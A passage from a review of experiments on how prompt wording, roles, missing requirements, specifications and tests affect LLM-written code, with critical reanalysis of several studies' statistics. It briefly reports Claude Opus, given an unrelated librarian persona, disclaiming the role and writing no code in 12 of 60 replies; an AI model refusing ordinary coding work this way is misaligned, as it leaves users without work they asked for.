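| Markdown | 0.890 | 129 | 8 |
| Original | 0.886 | 123 | 6 |
| YAML | 0.873 | 120 | 9 |
| Tuned | 0.748 | 104 | 30 |

None of the three new layouts differed significantly from the original. JSON's 1.5-point lead amounts to two or three tasks. Thureck and colleagues used tests that did not pair results by task, so they could have missed a small real advantage, but a large one is unlikely. The JSON and YAML layouts did make the ten programs for a task more alike.

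The tuned version did much worse. Its name is misleading, because nobody tuned it against test results. Thureck and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to make the docstrings clearer and more helpful without changing the signatures, and they checked only a sample of the output. They suggest that the new wording suited Mistral's model better than GPT-4o, that GPT-4o may have seen the original tasks in training, and that some rewritten docstrings may contain errors they missed.

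The pattern of failures favours the last explanation. The number of tasks with mixed results was similar in the original version (35) and the tuned one (30), but the number that failed every time rose from six to 30. Awkward phrasing should make a model less reliable on many tasks, whereas a docstring that has lost or changed a requirement should lead it to write the same wrong function repeatedly. Someone would have to read the 30 docstrings to confirm this.

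### Pressure, praise and favours

Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, tested tone on a larger scale. They took seven tactics from research on how people influence colleagues, including flattery, appeals to friendship, promises of credit and references to official policy, and wrote an opening text for each. The pressure tactic had two versions, both warning of "very negative consequences" for poor work. The neutral control was one sentence, "Generate a solution for the following coding problem."

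Five open-weight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, answered 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems with each of the nine openings. They also attempted 485 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real bugs in GitHub projects. The experiment produced about 180,000 replies.

On LiveCodeBench, the neutral sentence led to more correct programs than either pressure text (p = 0.002 and p = 0.03), and no tactic did significantly better than it. Programs written with the pressure texts also triggered more warnings from Bandit, a tool that looks for security weaknesses. These effects were small, and the choice of opening accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in correctness that the other factors left unexplained. On SWE-bench Verified, the opening had no significant effect on correctness. The choice of model mattered far more on both benchmarks.

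To illustrate the difference, Deaconu and colleagues print two programs that Llama 3.1 wrote for the problem of breaking a string into dictionary words with as few leftover characters as possible. Both programs are wrong as printed, though the paper describes the neutral one as correct. Given the string "abcd" and the words "abc" and "cd", the neutral program returns 2, but using "abc" leaves only one character over. The pressured program has a worse fault, because it returns 2 for the string "ab" even when "ab" is in the dictionary. The statistics are better evidence of the difference than these two programs.

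Urgency helped in the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues and hurt in the one by Deaconu and colleagues. In the former, extreme urgency raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 3.6 points, averaged over formats and roles. The difference between the experiments may come partly from the models and partly from the wording, since asking for thoroughness is different from making a threat. The controls also differ. The neutral prompt of Deaconu and colleagues states what the model should do, while the plain prompt of Jadhav and colleagues may not, so the urgent sentence in their experiment could have served partly as the missing request.

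### Roles that compete with the task

Salomon and colleagues also tested a role that, unlike the expert roles, did not fit the task. It was a biography of a research librarian that did not mention code or tell the model to refuse or hedge. Claude Opus opened most of its 60 replies with a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and 12 replies contained no code. Its average score fell from 0.92 to 0.67. With the same text, GPT-5.5 went from 0.97 to 0.95 and never disclaimed the role.

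The engineer roles changed style more than correctness. Similarly, the role line in CodePromptEval reduced code smells without raising pass rates. A biography of a minimalist engineer shortened Opus's replies by 30%, while one of a thorough engineer lengthened them by 16%. Baseline correctness was already so high that the experiment could hardly have detected a gain.

### What an explicit objective adds

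None of these experiments removes only the sentence that states the objective, so the evidence for its value is indirect. That evidence concerns two different functions of the sentence.

One job of a prompt is to ask for a complete function, in code, in a form that the receiving software can read. The o3-mini result suggests that without this request, a model can fail many tasks that it is able to solve. OpenAI advice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison similarly tells developers to be specific about the end goal and what counts as a successful response. Once the request is there, extra persuasion seems to add little. On LiveCodeBench, one neutral sentence did as well as or better than eight longer openings.

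A prompt must also specify what the program should do, and a general aim cannot replace details. Cheng and Mastropaolo's edge-case rule gives the goal of passing all the tests but names no edge cases. It brought no consistent gain, whereas the concrete examples in CodePromptEval raised GPT-4o's score. Changing the details can also hurt. In the tuned docstrings, rewriting the description lowered the score by about 14 points, far more than any change of layout, even though the role, request and signature stayed the same.

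## Experiments that remove requirements, and searches that add them

In the experiment by Thureck and colleagues, the rewritten docstrings lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points, probably because some of them had lost or changed a requirement. Other researchers have changed task descriptions on purpose, either deleting a requirement from a working prompt or adding text to a failing one until it works. Both methods deal with under-specification, where the prompt omits a requirement that the tests check.

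### What one missing requirement costs

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, created up to three edited versions of each problem in HumanEval and in a LiveCodeBench set of 1,055 problems. One version lacked a single requirement, such as a sorting rule, a limit on the input or the behaviour in an edge case. Another used vaguer words, such as "arrange" for "sort". The third kept the content but added typing errors, broken brackets or bad indentation. GPT-5-mini wrote the edits and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B checked them. According to that check, 89% of the HumanEval deletions and 85% of the LiveCodeBench ones removed exactly one requirement and changed nothing else.

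Ten models then wrote one program for each version. The table gives the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

| Edit | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Formatting noise | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Removing a requirement from the prompt lowered every model's score on HumanEval, by between 7.9 points (CodeLlama-7B) and 15.3 points (DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B). A missing requirement should hurt strong models as well as weak ones, and even the strongest lost points. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.3% to 86.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 95.7% to 86.0%, a loss of 9.7 points, or 16 problems, each.

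In a companion paper, *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) ran the same ten models on MBPP, whose descriptions are often a single sentence. Removing a requirement lowered scores by 5.1 to 10.8 points. The effect of a deletion depends on whether the model's default interpretation is correct. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that sorts a matrix in ascending order by the sum of its rows. The edited version omits "in ascending order", but most programmers would assume that order anyway.

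### Why LiveCodeBench lost so little

Akli and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to repetition. In a LiveCodeBench problem, the description, limits, format statement and worked samples often carry the same information. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of n distinct positive integers in which no two different elements add up to k. The edited version omits "distinct positive". Taken literally, it has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum arbitrarily low. But the prompt still includes a sample with n = 5, k = 4 and the answer 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, so both missing words can be inferred from it.

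They also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt contributes as the model produces its next word. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the weight fell on the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% fell on the format statement and the samples, which the deletions usually left intact. This supports the explanation only weakly, since those parts also take up more of a LiveCodeBench prompt.

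Other differences between the benchmarks must account for some of the gap. Many of the models scored low on LiveCodeBench before any edit, which limited how far they could fall. StarCoder2-15B, for example, solved 6.8% of the problems, so it could lose at most 6.8 points. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 started above 50% and make a fairer comparison. They lost 4.0 and 1.5 points, still well below their losses on HumanEval. The deletions may also differ in kind, because contest problems list limits such as the largest possible N, and a program can compute the right answer without knowing them, although it may be too slow.

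The average loss was only 0.9 points, but at least two models lost significantly more passing programs than they gained. On LiveCodeBench, 105 of GPT-5-mini's programs went from passing to failing after a deletion, and 65 went the other way. McNemar's test gives 40²/170, or 9.4, far above the significance threshold of 3.84. (The table labels these counts GPT-4o-mini, but they match GPT-5-mini's scores.) CodeLlama-34B had 30 losses and 10 gains, for a statistic of 10.0. Across all ten models, there were 387 losses and 294 gains, which is less balanced than the paper's average ratio of 0.89 suggests.

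### The road-network problem

Akli and colleagues were most interested in the gains. Their leading example comes from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. The problem describes N cities joined by roads, with exactly one route between any two cities, and asks for the shortest journey that visits every city.

A traveller who must return to the start has to use every road twice, so the round trip is twice the total length of the roads. A traveller who may stop anywhere saves the trip back from the last city. The saving is greatest if the journey begins and ends at the two cities that are farthest apart. The shortest journey is therefore

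2 × total − diameter

where the diameter is the length of the longest route between any two cities. The official solution by en_translator, in *Tree and Hamilton Path 2*, proves the formula and finds the diameter with two searches. The program starts at any city, finds the city farthest from it, and then measures the distance from that city to the one farthest from it.

The original prompt limited each road's length to between 1 and 10⁹, and a note in a sample warned about overflow. The model's program subtracted the longest single road instead of the diameter. The printed numbers fit a sample in which three roads of lengths 2, 3 and 4 meet in one city. Twice the total length is 18 and the diameter is 3 + 4 = 7, so the right answer is 18 − 7 = 11. The program returned 18 − 4 = 14. Without the line about road lengths in the prompt, the model wrote the two searches and got 11.

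Akli and colleagues believe that the limit and the overflow note steered the model towards a memorised shortcut that is correct only for star-shaped networks. Their account of the shortcut is wrong, because in a star the diameter is the sum of the two longest roads. Subtracting one road works only if there are just two cities. The overflow warning was irrelevant because Python integers don't overflow. It may still have distracted the model, but one failure and one success cannot establish that. Running each version of the prompt 50 times would give much better evidence.

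They read all 54 cases in which a deletion turned a failing Claude Sonnet 4 program into a passing one. In 21 cases the failing program had the right algorithm but misread the input. They suggest that limits written in LeetCode's style led the model to handle input as LeetCode problems do. They blamed the deleted line for a wrong algorithm in 19 cases and for a faulty optimisation in nine, and found no cause in four. They also read 52 cases in which vaguer wording helped Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and most often credited new variable names or more general nouns, with 14 cases each.

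One of their examples involves exchanging currencies along a chain of countries. The original program worked backwards from the last country, so money gained in one exchange could not pay for the next. When the prompt said "resource" instead of "currency", the new program worked forwards and passed. They propose that "currency" carries a financial association with reversed chains. This is possible, but they knew the outcome before they looked for a cause, and almost any difference in wording could suggest one. They describe the study as a source of hypotheses that need controlled experiments.

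### Comparing the gains with those from typing errors

If deleting a requirement helps because the requirement was misleading, deletions should help more often than edits that change nothing of substance. Akli and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it can be made from their figures. They report how many results changed on LiveCodeBench for all edits together, for vaguer wording and for deletions. Subtracting the last two from the first gives the number for formatting noise. The result is a net loss of 42 programs, which agrees with the small drop in pass rates they report for noise.

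| Edit | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Problems that improved for two or more models | Number expected if gains fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | 411 | 429 | 69 | 58 |
| One requirement removed | 294 | 387 | 27 | 31 |
| Formatting noise | 296 | 338 | not reported | – |

Deleting a requirement fixed 294 programs, and adding typos throughout the prompt fixed 296. Deletions therefore fix programs no more often than harmless noise does, but they break programs somewhat more often.

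Each result also comes from only one program per prompt. The models always chose their most probable next word, so repeating a run should give the same program, but any change to the prompt can change whether a model passes a borderline problem. If small changes in wording make a model pass a problem half the time, the original prompt will fail and the edited one will pass in a quarter of cases, even if the edit has no systematic effect.

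Akli and colleagues tried to rule out luck by looking for problems that improved for at least two models. Gains outnumbered losses on these problems by more than three to one, but largely because of how they chose the problems. The last column of the table gives a rough baseline, found by scattering each model's gains at random over the 1,055 problems. After a deletion, 27 problems improved for two or more models, compared with about 31 expected by chance. Vaguer wording did slightly better than chance. It also improved 15 problems for three or more models, compared with about six expected, so a real effect of wording is plausible on a few problems. The baseline is rough because gains are more likely on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

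The losses on HumanEval are far too lopsided for this explanation. Removing a requirement there broke 240 programs and fixed 47.

### Function names as cues

On HumanEval, the vaguer versions often changed the function's name as well as its description. Akli and colleagues separated the two effects by testing the new descriptions with the original names. Based on their scores, rewording the description lowered performance by 3.9 points on average over the ten models, and changing the name lowered it by a further 3.2. The effect of the name varied widely, with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B losing 9.1 points, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B staying the same, and CodeLlama-34B gaining 3.6. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 158 of the 164 problems with reworded descriptions and the original names, and 146 when the names changed too.

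They interpret this as evidence that a familiar name helps a model recall a solution it saw in training. This is likely on HumanEval, since some base models can write out most of its problems from memory. But a name also carries information, and the renaming can remove other details too. In their example, `intersperse(numbers: List[int], delimeter: int)` becomes `place_between(items, filler)`, which also drops the types, so some of the drop in performance may come from missing information about the interface. Renaming functions in problems newer than a model's training data would help separate the two explanations.

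### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, changed HumanEval and MBPP more heavily. They had GPT-4 write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each description. Five reviewers checked these versions, and the researchers revised any that looked unnatural or lacked the intended defect. The table shows pass@1 (%) on HumanEval for the larger models tested.

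| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.3 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 9.1 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 |

The losses from incomplete descriptions are about twice those that Akli and colleagues found for the same DeepSeek and CodeLlama models, probably because Larbi and colleagues often removed much more than one requirement. One HumanEval prompt contains a signature, two examples and a request for the greatest common divisor of two integers. Its incomplete version drops the signature, the examples and the word "greatest", and asks only for a program to "calculate the common divisor with two values". The losses therefore reflect missing interface information as well as missing descriptions of behaviour, and the factorial experiments had already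 shown that a signature matters.

The near-zero scores on contradictory descriptions mainly show that models obeyed the added text. In one description, the function strlen must return the length of a string "in string format", while the tests still expect an integer, so a model that follows the new instruction fails. The scores give little evidence of how well a model could resolve a contradiction if it could ask.

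Most of the faulty programs ran without an error, so a developer who checked only that the code runs would miss them. On the original HumanEval prompts, 24% of GPT-4's programs ran but gave wrong results. This rose to 54% with incomplete descriptions and 65% with ambiguous ones.

Models were poor at spotting unclear descriptions in advance. Larbi and colleagues asked them to sort clear descriptions from unclear ones, and the best Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.47, where 1 is perfect sorting and 0 is guessing.

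In the companion paper on defective descriptions, Akli and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, to classify descriptions as clean, vague, under-specified or badly formatted. It scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that balances missed defects against false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.56 with four labelled examples in its prompt. The small model most often confused clean and under-specified descriptions, because the remaining text doesn't show that a requirement is missing.

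The detector also flagged 83 of 456 unedited benchmark descriptions. Three researchers reviewed the 33 from MBPP and agreed that 24 were under-specified. One describes a function to filter a dictionary based on values but doesn't give the condition. The reviewers did not read a matching set of unflagged descriptions, so there is no baseline for comparing the 24 of 33.

Akli and colleagues add that models almost never solve the flagged problems, but the results in their table contradict this. The 91% failure rate they quote for MBPP is the share of problems that at least one of the ten models failed. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 18 of the 33 flagged MBPP problems (55%), close to its 53% on MBPP as a whole. It solved 70% of the flagged LiveCodeBench problems, well above its 51% overall.

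### Rewriting prompts until they pass

Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, looked for text to add to a failing prompt to repair it. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, the tasks in BigCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model tried every task ten times, and the researchers kept the tasks it failed every time. There were 2,369 such failures across the four models.

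The model then saw its failing code with the test errors and tried again, for up to five rounds. This produced working code in 986 cases. For each, the researchers showed the model the failed attempts, the errors and the working code, and asked for a new prompt that would produce a correct program from the start. They counted the new prompt as a success if at least one of ten programs written from it passed, which happened in 690 cases.

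Pairs of researchers compared the old and new prompts. They excluded rewrites that contained the solution's code or requirements too specific to write without having read the tests. They derived ten guidelines from the rest. The table shows how many of 627 rewrites applied each guideline, and a rewrite could apply several.

| What the rewrite added or changed | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic detail | 57% | The formula that defines the Jacobsthal numbers |
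| Input and output format | 44% | The exact labels for the axes of a plot |
| More examples | 24% | Calls with empty lists |
| Postconditions (what must be true of the result) | 23% | A minus sign before negative binary numbers |
| Libraries and their purpose | 19% | Using defaultdict to count letters |
| Exceptions and error messages | 12% | A KeyError when a product is missing |
| More assertive language | 9% | "Ensure that" |
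| Preconditions (what must be true of the input) | 7% | A backup folder with enough free space |
| Consistent names for variables | 3% | "Target" instead of "Destination" |
| Conditions written out in full | 1% | A second condition in place of "otherwise" |

The 57% for algorithmic detail is not clear evidence for strategic guidance, because the category mixes two kinds of text and the combined figure can't show which had more effect. Some of the text specifies what the function must compute, such as a formula for the Jacobsthal numbers, which a model that doesn't know the sequence needs. Other text gives advice about method. In another rewrite, for example, GPT-4o mini added that the function should search for divisors only up to the square root of the input.

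*More Than a Score* used a different method and arrived at a similar list. It attributed the gains Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder models made with more detailed prompts mainly to explicit input and output specifications, edge-case handling and step-by-step breakdowns. The benefit of extra detail varied by task.

Midolo and colleagues print one pair of prompts in full. The original asks for a function that converts a decimal number to its binary equivalent, as a string with no leading zeros. Every program that GPT-4o mini wrote from it failed. A common Python solution, `bin(n)[2:]`, removes the first two characters of the string that `bin` returns. This works for 5, which `bin` converts to `0b101`, but −5 becomes `-0b101`, so the function returns `b101`. The new prompt states that a negative number needs a minus sign and that zero should return `"0"`.

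The rewrite fixed the task by making a decision that the original author had left open. Another project might want two's complement, the form in which computers usually store negative integers. The model inferred the right convention from the failing tests, but a developer writing a prompt for a new function has no such tests. Benchmarks built from whole repositories have a similar problem when only the hidden tests specify an interface.

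### Why the successful rewrites are not a test of the guidelines

The model that rewrote the prompts was given both the errors and a correct program, so a successful prompt may have worked because of the particular fact it contained. An instruction to specify the output format does not supply that fact, although it can remind a developer to include it.

The shares in the table also have no comparison group. Of the 986 cases with working code, 296 did not lead to a successful prompt. If 57% of those failed rewrites also added algorithmic detail, the addition would not distinguish successful rewrites from failed ones. Models tend to write longer and more explicit text when asked to improve a prompt, so the most common additions may only reflect that tendency.

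Every task in the sample had failed at the start, so the experiment could detect improvements from the guidelines but not harm to prompts that already worked. The success rule was also generous, since one pass in ten was enough.

Testing the guidelines would require fixing them in advance, applying them to new tasks without access to the tests, and including tasks the model already solves. Trials that place a fixed specification text before every task come closer to this design. Midolo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the guidelines work, and they plan controlled experiments.

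They did survey 50 practitioners from their professional network. The most popular guideline was to specify the input and output format, which 88% considered useful. Respondents also rated examples highly, although fewer than half used them in at least a quarter of their prompts. Seven people volunteered that they add more context, such as the signatures of other functions in the project. The survey records what developers believe and recall doing, which may differ from what improves their code.

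### Rules that rewrite unseen problems

Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, learned rewriting rules on one set of problems and tested them on another. Each rule names a pattern in the text, a small edit to make where it appears, and exceptions. One rule turns limits in mathematical notation into plain English, so that "1 ≤ n ≤ 10⁵" becomes "n is at least 1 and at most 100000". The rules may restate or reorder information but may not add any, so unlike the rewrites by Midolo and colleagues, they cannot supply a missing requirement.

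The search began with six hand-written rules. GPT-5-mini proposed changes after seeing which problems a set of rules had fixed or broken, GPT-4o-mini applied the rules to the problem text, and a separate model wrote the code. Most new sets were kept only if they led to at least one more solved problem than the previous set on a fresh batch of 40. After ten generations, the researchers picked the set that did best on 100 reserved problems and tested it on 300 others. They repeated this for two models and two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and the interview-difficulty problems in APPS.

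The table counts only test problems that the model had failed with the original text. For comparison, it includes a method in which the model sees its failed program and the error message and tries to correct the code.

| Model and benchmark | Failed problems | Fixed by the rules | Fixed from the error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 194 | 23 (11.9%) | 9 (4.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, APPS | 268 | 22 (8.2%) | 6 (2.2%) |
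| Codestral-22B, LiveCodeBench | 190 | 41 (21.6%) | 15 (7.9%) |
| Codestral-22B, APPS | 253 | 35 (13.8%) | 15 (5.9%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 72 | 26 (36.1%) | 20 (27.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, APPS | 108 | 30 (27.8%) | 22 (20.4%) |

The rules for Claude Haiku 4.5 came unchanged from the search with Codestral, so they carried over to unseen problems and to a model not used in the search.

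Some of these repairs would have happened with any new wording. In the earlier experiment on LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording alone turned 5.5% of Codestral's failures and 6.2% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's into passes. The learned rules did clearly better, so they probably have a real effect. But the comparison is loose because both models started from much higher scores in the later paper. With the original text, Codestral solved 37% of that paper's 300 test problems, compared with 23% of all 1,055 in the earlier experiment. That difference is larger than most effects in this section. The best control would be to have GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the problems without any rules.

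It is uncertain how much the search itself contributed. When it started without the hand-written rules, it produced some of them again and improved its training score, but the result did not generalise to the test problems. Scoring the six original rules alone on the test problems would show how much ten generations of search added.

The rules' effect on prompts that already work is also unknown, because the researchers applied them only after a failure. A coding tool with tests to detect failures could do the same. But a fixed template applies its text to every task, and on HumanEval rewording broke more programs than it fixed. Akli and colleagues list a trial on all prompts as future work.

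All four searches produced a rule that replaces a specific function name with a neutral one, except where the name belongs to an online judge's interface. Removing a misleading name can only help on problems that a model has already failed. But the rule is unsuitable for most templates, because other files in a project may depend on the original name.

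## Paired trials of specifications and tests placed in the prompt

Midolo and colleagues did not test their guidelines on new tasks. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 ran every task with and without a set of tests or a specification added to the prompt. A specification states what must be true of the program.

### One function in four forms

Suppose a developer wants a function, `split_bill(total, people)`, that divides a bill into shares of whole cents. The prompt could state the requirements in any of these forms.

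| Form | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Prose rules | Return one share per person, in whole cents. The shares add up to the total, no two differ by more than one cent, and larger shares come first. Raise a ValueError if the total is negative or there are no people. |
| Preconditions and postconditions | Requires: total ≥ 0, people ≥ 1. Ensures: the result r has one entry per person, sum(r) = total, max(r) − min(r) ≤ 1, and the entries never increase. |
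| Formal logic | (total ≥ 0 ∧ people ≥ 1) ⟹ (len(r) = people ∧ Σ r[i] = total ∧ ∀ i < j: 0 ≤ r[i] − r[j] ≤ 1) |
| Tests | `split_bill(1000, 3) == [334, 333, 333]`; `split_bill(0, 2) == [0, 0]`; `split_bill(1000, 0)` raises ValueError |

The caller must meet the preconditions, and the function must then meet the postconditions, so together they form a contract. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) traces the idea to work on program proofs by Hoare and Dijkstra and to Meyer's "design by contract".

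The four forms differ slightly in content. The precondition rules out a bill with no people but does not define what the function should do if it receives one, so the ValueError appears only in the prose and the tests. The formal line is the most exact, and verification software can check a program against it. The tests specify exact behavior for only three inputs. A program that gives all the leftover cents to the first person passes all three, but it splits 1,001 cents into 335, 333 and 333.

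### A fixed preamble before 50 backend tasks

Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, tested a 267-word preamble of prose that does not refer to any particular task. It describes the model as a senior backend engineer in a regulated financial and healthcare codebase and names the Python version, but most of it is rules. Amounts of money must be decimals or whole cents, because binary floating-point numbers cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. Every timestamp must carry a time zone. A handler for requests that may arrive twice, such as payments, must be idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. Other rules cover passwords, database queries, redirects and file paths.

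Dhuri drew the 50 tasks from experience with backend systems in finance, healthcare and insurance. They include a partial refund, a handler that records payment events, and a password reset. The task texts do not mention the preamble's rules. The text of the refund task, for example, does not mention decimals. On 5 and 6 September 2026, five models each wrote two programs per task, one with the preamble and one without it, for a total of 500.

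Dhuri pre-registered the trial, freezing the hypotheses, the analysis software and a list of results that would count against the claim before generating any code. Dhuri also ruled out regenerating any successful output. Nine automatic checkers searched each program's code for defects such as floating-point numbers used for money or a payment handler that could charge twice. They checked each program only for the defects assigned to its task, and counted each type of defect once. Bandit, a security scanner developed independently of the trial, examined the same programs.

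The table gives the number of defects the checkers found. The last two columns count the tasks on which a model's program had fewer findings with the preamble than without it, and the tasks on which it had more.

| Model | Defects without preamble | Defects with preamble | Checkers: tasks better / worse | Bandit: tasks better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 | 24 / 2 | 8 / 2 |
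| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 | 21 / 1 | 10 / 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 | 2 | 24 / 1 | 7 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 | 17 / 0 | 8 / 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 | 9 / 1 | 9 / 0 |
| Total | 148 | 23 | 95 / 5 | 42 / 5 |

The checkers found 84% fewer defects overall, and the improvement was statistically significant for every model after a correction for five tests. Bandit's count of medium- and high-severity issues fell from 53 to 11. Money tasks had the largest drop in defects, from 66 to 8. Defects in idempotency fell from 32 to 2, and those in authentication and access fell from 19 to 8. In ten of the date and time tasks, defects fell from 31 to 5.

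No model produced defects on the other two date and time tasks, with or without the preamble. One was a billing cutoff for a company working across US time zones, and the other was a nightly job at 02:30 New York time that had to keep working through clock changes. Both task descriptions already emphasized time zones, so Dhuri argues that the preamble had nothing to add. This result is expected if the preamble helps by supplying a missing fact, as signatures and examples do in CodePromptEval.

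Dhuri also observes that the preamble removed the most defects from the models that started with the most, and concludes that it supplies the discipline a model lacks. Some of that pattern is arithmetic, because a model that starts with 12 defects cannot lose more than 12. The preamble removed 93% of the original defects for Qwen, 91% for DeepSeek, 85% for Claude, 80% for Gemini and 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model with the fewest initial defects had the smallest percentage reduction, but the percentages for the other four do not follow the order of their starting counts.

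### Objections to the trial, and the replies

Dhuri wrote the preamble, the tasks and the checkers, so the checkers look for exactly the defects that the preamble forbids. This overlap is defensible because the claim being tested is that stating a rule changes the code. The checkers read the code's structure, so a model that repeats the rule about decimals but then uses floating-point money still fails. A manual review of 18 randomly chosen findings also found no false alarms, although Dhuri did the reviewing. These points give good support for the direction of the result, but each task was written to exercise one of the rules, so the 84% figure probably overstates the gain on a typical week's work.

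Bandit provides some independent support, but it cannot confirm the largest gains because it has no rules for money arithmetic or idempotency, which account for 88 of the 125 defects the preamble removed. An exact sign test on the Bandit columns of the table is significant only for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol; the p-values for the other three models are between 0.07 and 0.11. One of the registered questions was whether any hypothesis had failed in most of the models. Dhuri answered no, citing the checkers, although fewer Bandit findings was also a registered hypothesis. Bandit's counts are treated as descriptive in the trial, and they change in the same direction for all five models.

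The trial did not test whether the programs work. A refund function can store money as decimals and still calculate the wrong refund. Dhuri acknowledges this and notes that generic security reminders have sometimes made code less likely to compile. In a check added after the trial, all but one of the complete programs compiled. The trial also did not measure compatibility with existing software. Under the preamble, handlers must require an idempotency key from the caller, so they may reject requests from existing software that does not send one.

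The hardest question is whether the rules themselves caused the gain, since the preamble also adds a role and 267 words of text, and may lead a model to deliberate longer before it writes code. The trial did not include a neutral text of the same length or a request to reason first, either of which would have helped to separate these effects. Dhuri plans to add both controls in a follow-up. Dhuri also argues that extra deliberation alone gives a model no reason to adopt decimals or idempotency keys, and that the two time-zone tasks showed no change, as they should if the content of the rules is what matters.

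The second reply is weak because the programs for those tasks had no defects without the preamble, so no improvement would be expected under any explanation. Comparing tasks is more useful. Without the preamble, the ten programs for the two time-zone tasks had no defects, while the 50 programs for the other ten date tasks had 31. That suggests a mention of time zones in the task is enough, but the evidence comes from two tasks. Three of the other ten also mention time zones, and Dhuri did not analyse them separately. Their outputs are public, so someone could check whether they had fewer defects per program than the remaining seven.

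Programs that were cut off in the trial also suggest that the preamble made at least one model reason for longer. Sixteen programs broke off in the middle of a statement. Claude wrote 14 of them, 12 in response to prompts with the preamble. Dhuri blames a transmission fault, because the files are far shorter than the output limit. But Claude's reasoning counts towards that limit, and it had already used up an earlier, lower limit on several preamble prompts, leaving the answers empty. A transmission fault should also affect prompts with and without the preamble about equally. Longer reasoning with the preamble would explain both the cut-off programs and the empty answers.

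The checkers that need to parse a program could find nothing in the broken files, which favoured the preamble. Leaving out the affected pairs did not change the result. Of the 20 tasks where Claude's results still differed, 19 improved. This analysis covered only the checkers. Bandit also has to parse a file, so Claude's 10 to 0 result there may be somewhat inflated.

### Reasoning as a rival explanation

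The missing control matters because another study included it and found a large effect. Garg's study concerned specification-driven development, in which a team writes and reviews a specification before any person or model writes code. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) notes that in the lightest version of this practice, the code becomes the main artefact once it exists, and the specification may go out of date. In September 2025, GitHub released Spec Kit, a toolkit for the approach that takes a project from a prose specification to code, with a consistency check and a task breakdown in between.

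Most evidence for the approach comes from case studies. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) followed such a workflow in detail but had no comparison group. Dhuri cites a banking application in which Marri's written security principles cut detected weaknesses from 11 to 3. That case involved one developer and one model, and had no control. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) is the plan for a study in which developers refine a specification and its tests before the model writes code.

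Garg describes the experiment in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026). Two strong coding assistants worked on ten families of single-function tasks. When they wrote the code directly, 59% of the results passed, compared with 92% when they wrote a specification first and 95% when they reasoned about edge cases first but wrote no specification. The difference between the last two was not significant, so reasoning about edge cases alone accounted for the whole apparent gain from specifications on these easy tasks.

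This does not refute Dhuri's result, because the two kinds of specification differ. In Garg's experiment the model wrote the specification itself, so the text contained only what the model already knew or could infer from the task. Dhuri's preamble contained a person's decisions, such as rounding half a cent up and only at the final step. A model can work out by reasoning that money needs exact arithmetic, but not which rounding convention a company uses. The two results are consistent if models can recover the rules that most programmers would agree on by reasoning, and need the written text for the rest. Adding a reason-first group to Dhuri's design and breaking down the results by rule would test this.

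Garg also tried a harder task, a banking service with 20 rules, including one that a transfer must never create or destroy money. A weaker model passed 23.8% both when it wrote the code directly and when one prompt asked for a specification and then the code. When it wrote the specification and the code in separate steps, it passed 45%, and half as many builds failed to assemble. A strong model gained only about two points. Garg concludes that how a specification reaches the model matters more than whether there is one. This is at best a hypothesis, because there were only four runs (p ≈ 0.18) and the two-step method gave the model a second pass at the problem.

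In a separate part of the study, five people reviewed generated banking code with or without the approved specification. They found about the same share of the real defects either way, 52.5% with it and 51.8% without. With the specification, they tied 81% of their findings to a named requirement. Without it they tied none, because they had no requirements to cite. A review took 48 minutes with the specification and 27 without.

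### Tests in the prompt

Of the forms of specification, tests most clearly raise pass rates, though partly because of how researchers measure those rates. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models the 148 hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, using the benchmark's short descriptions. Some prompts contained only the description. Others added all or about half of the task's tests, with or without an instruction not to use them. The table shows pass@1 (%).

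| Model | Description only | Half the tests | All tests | All tests, "do not use" |
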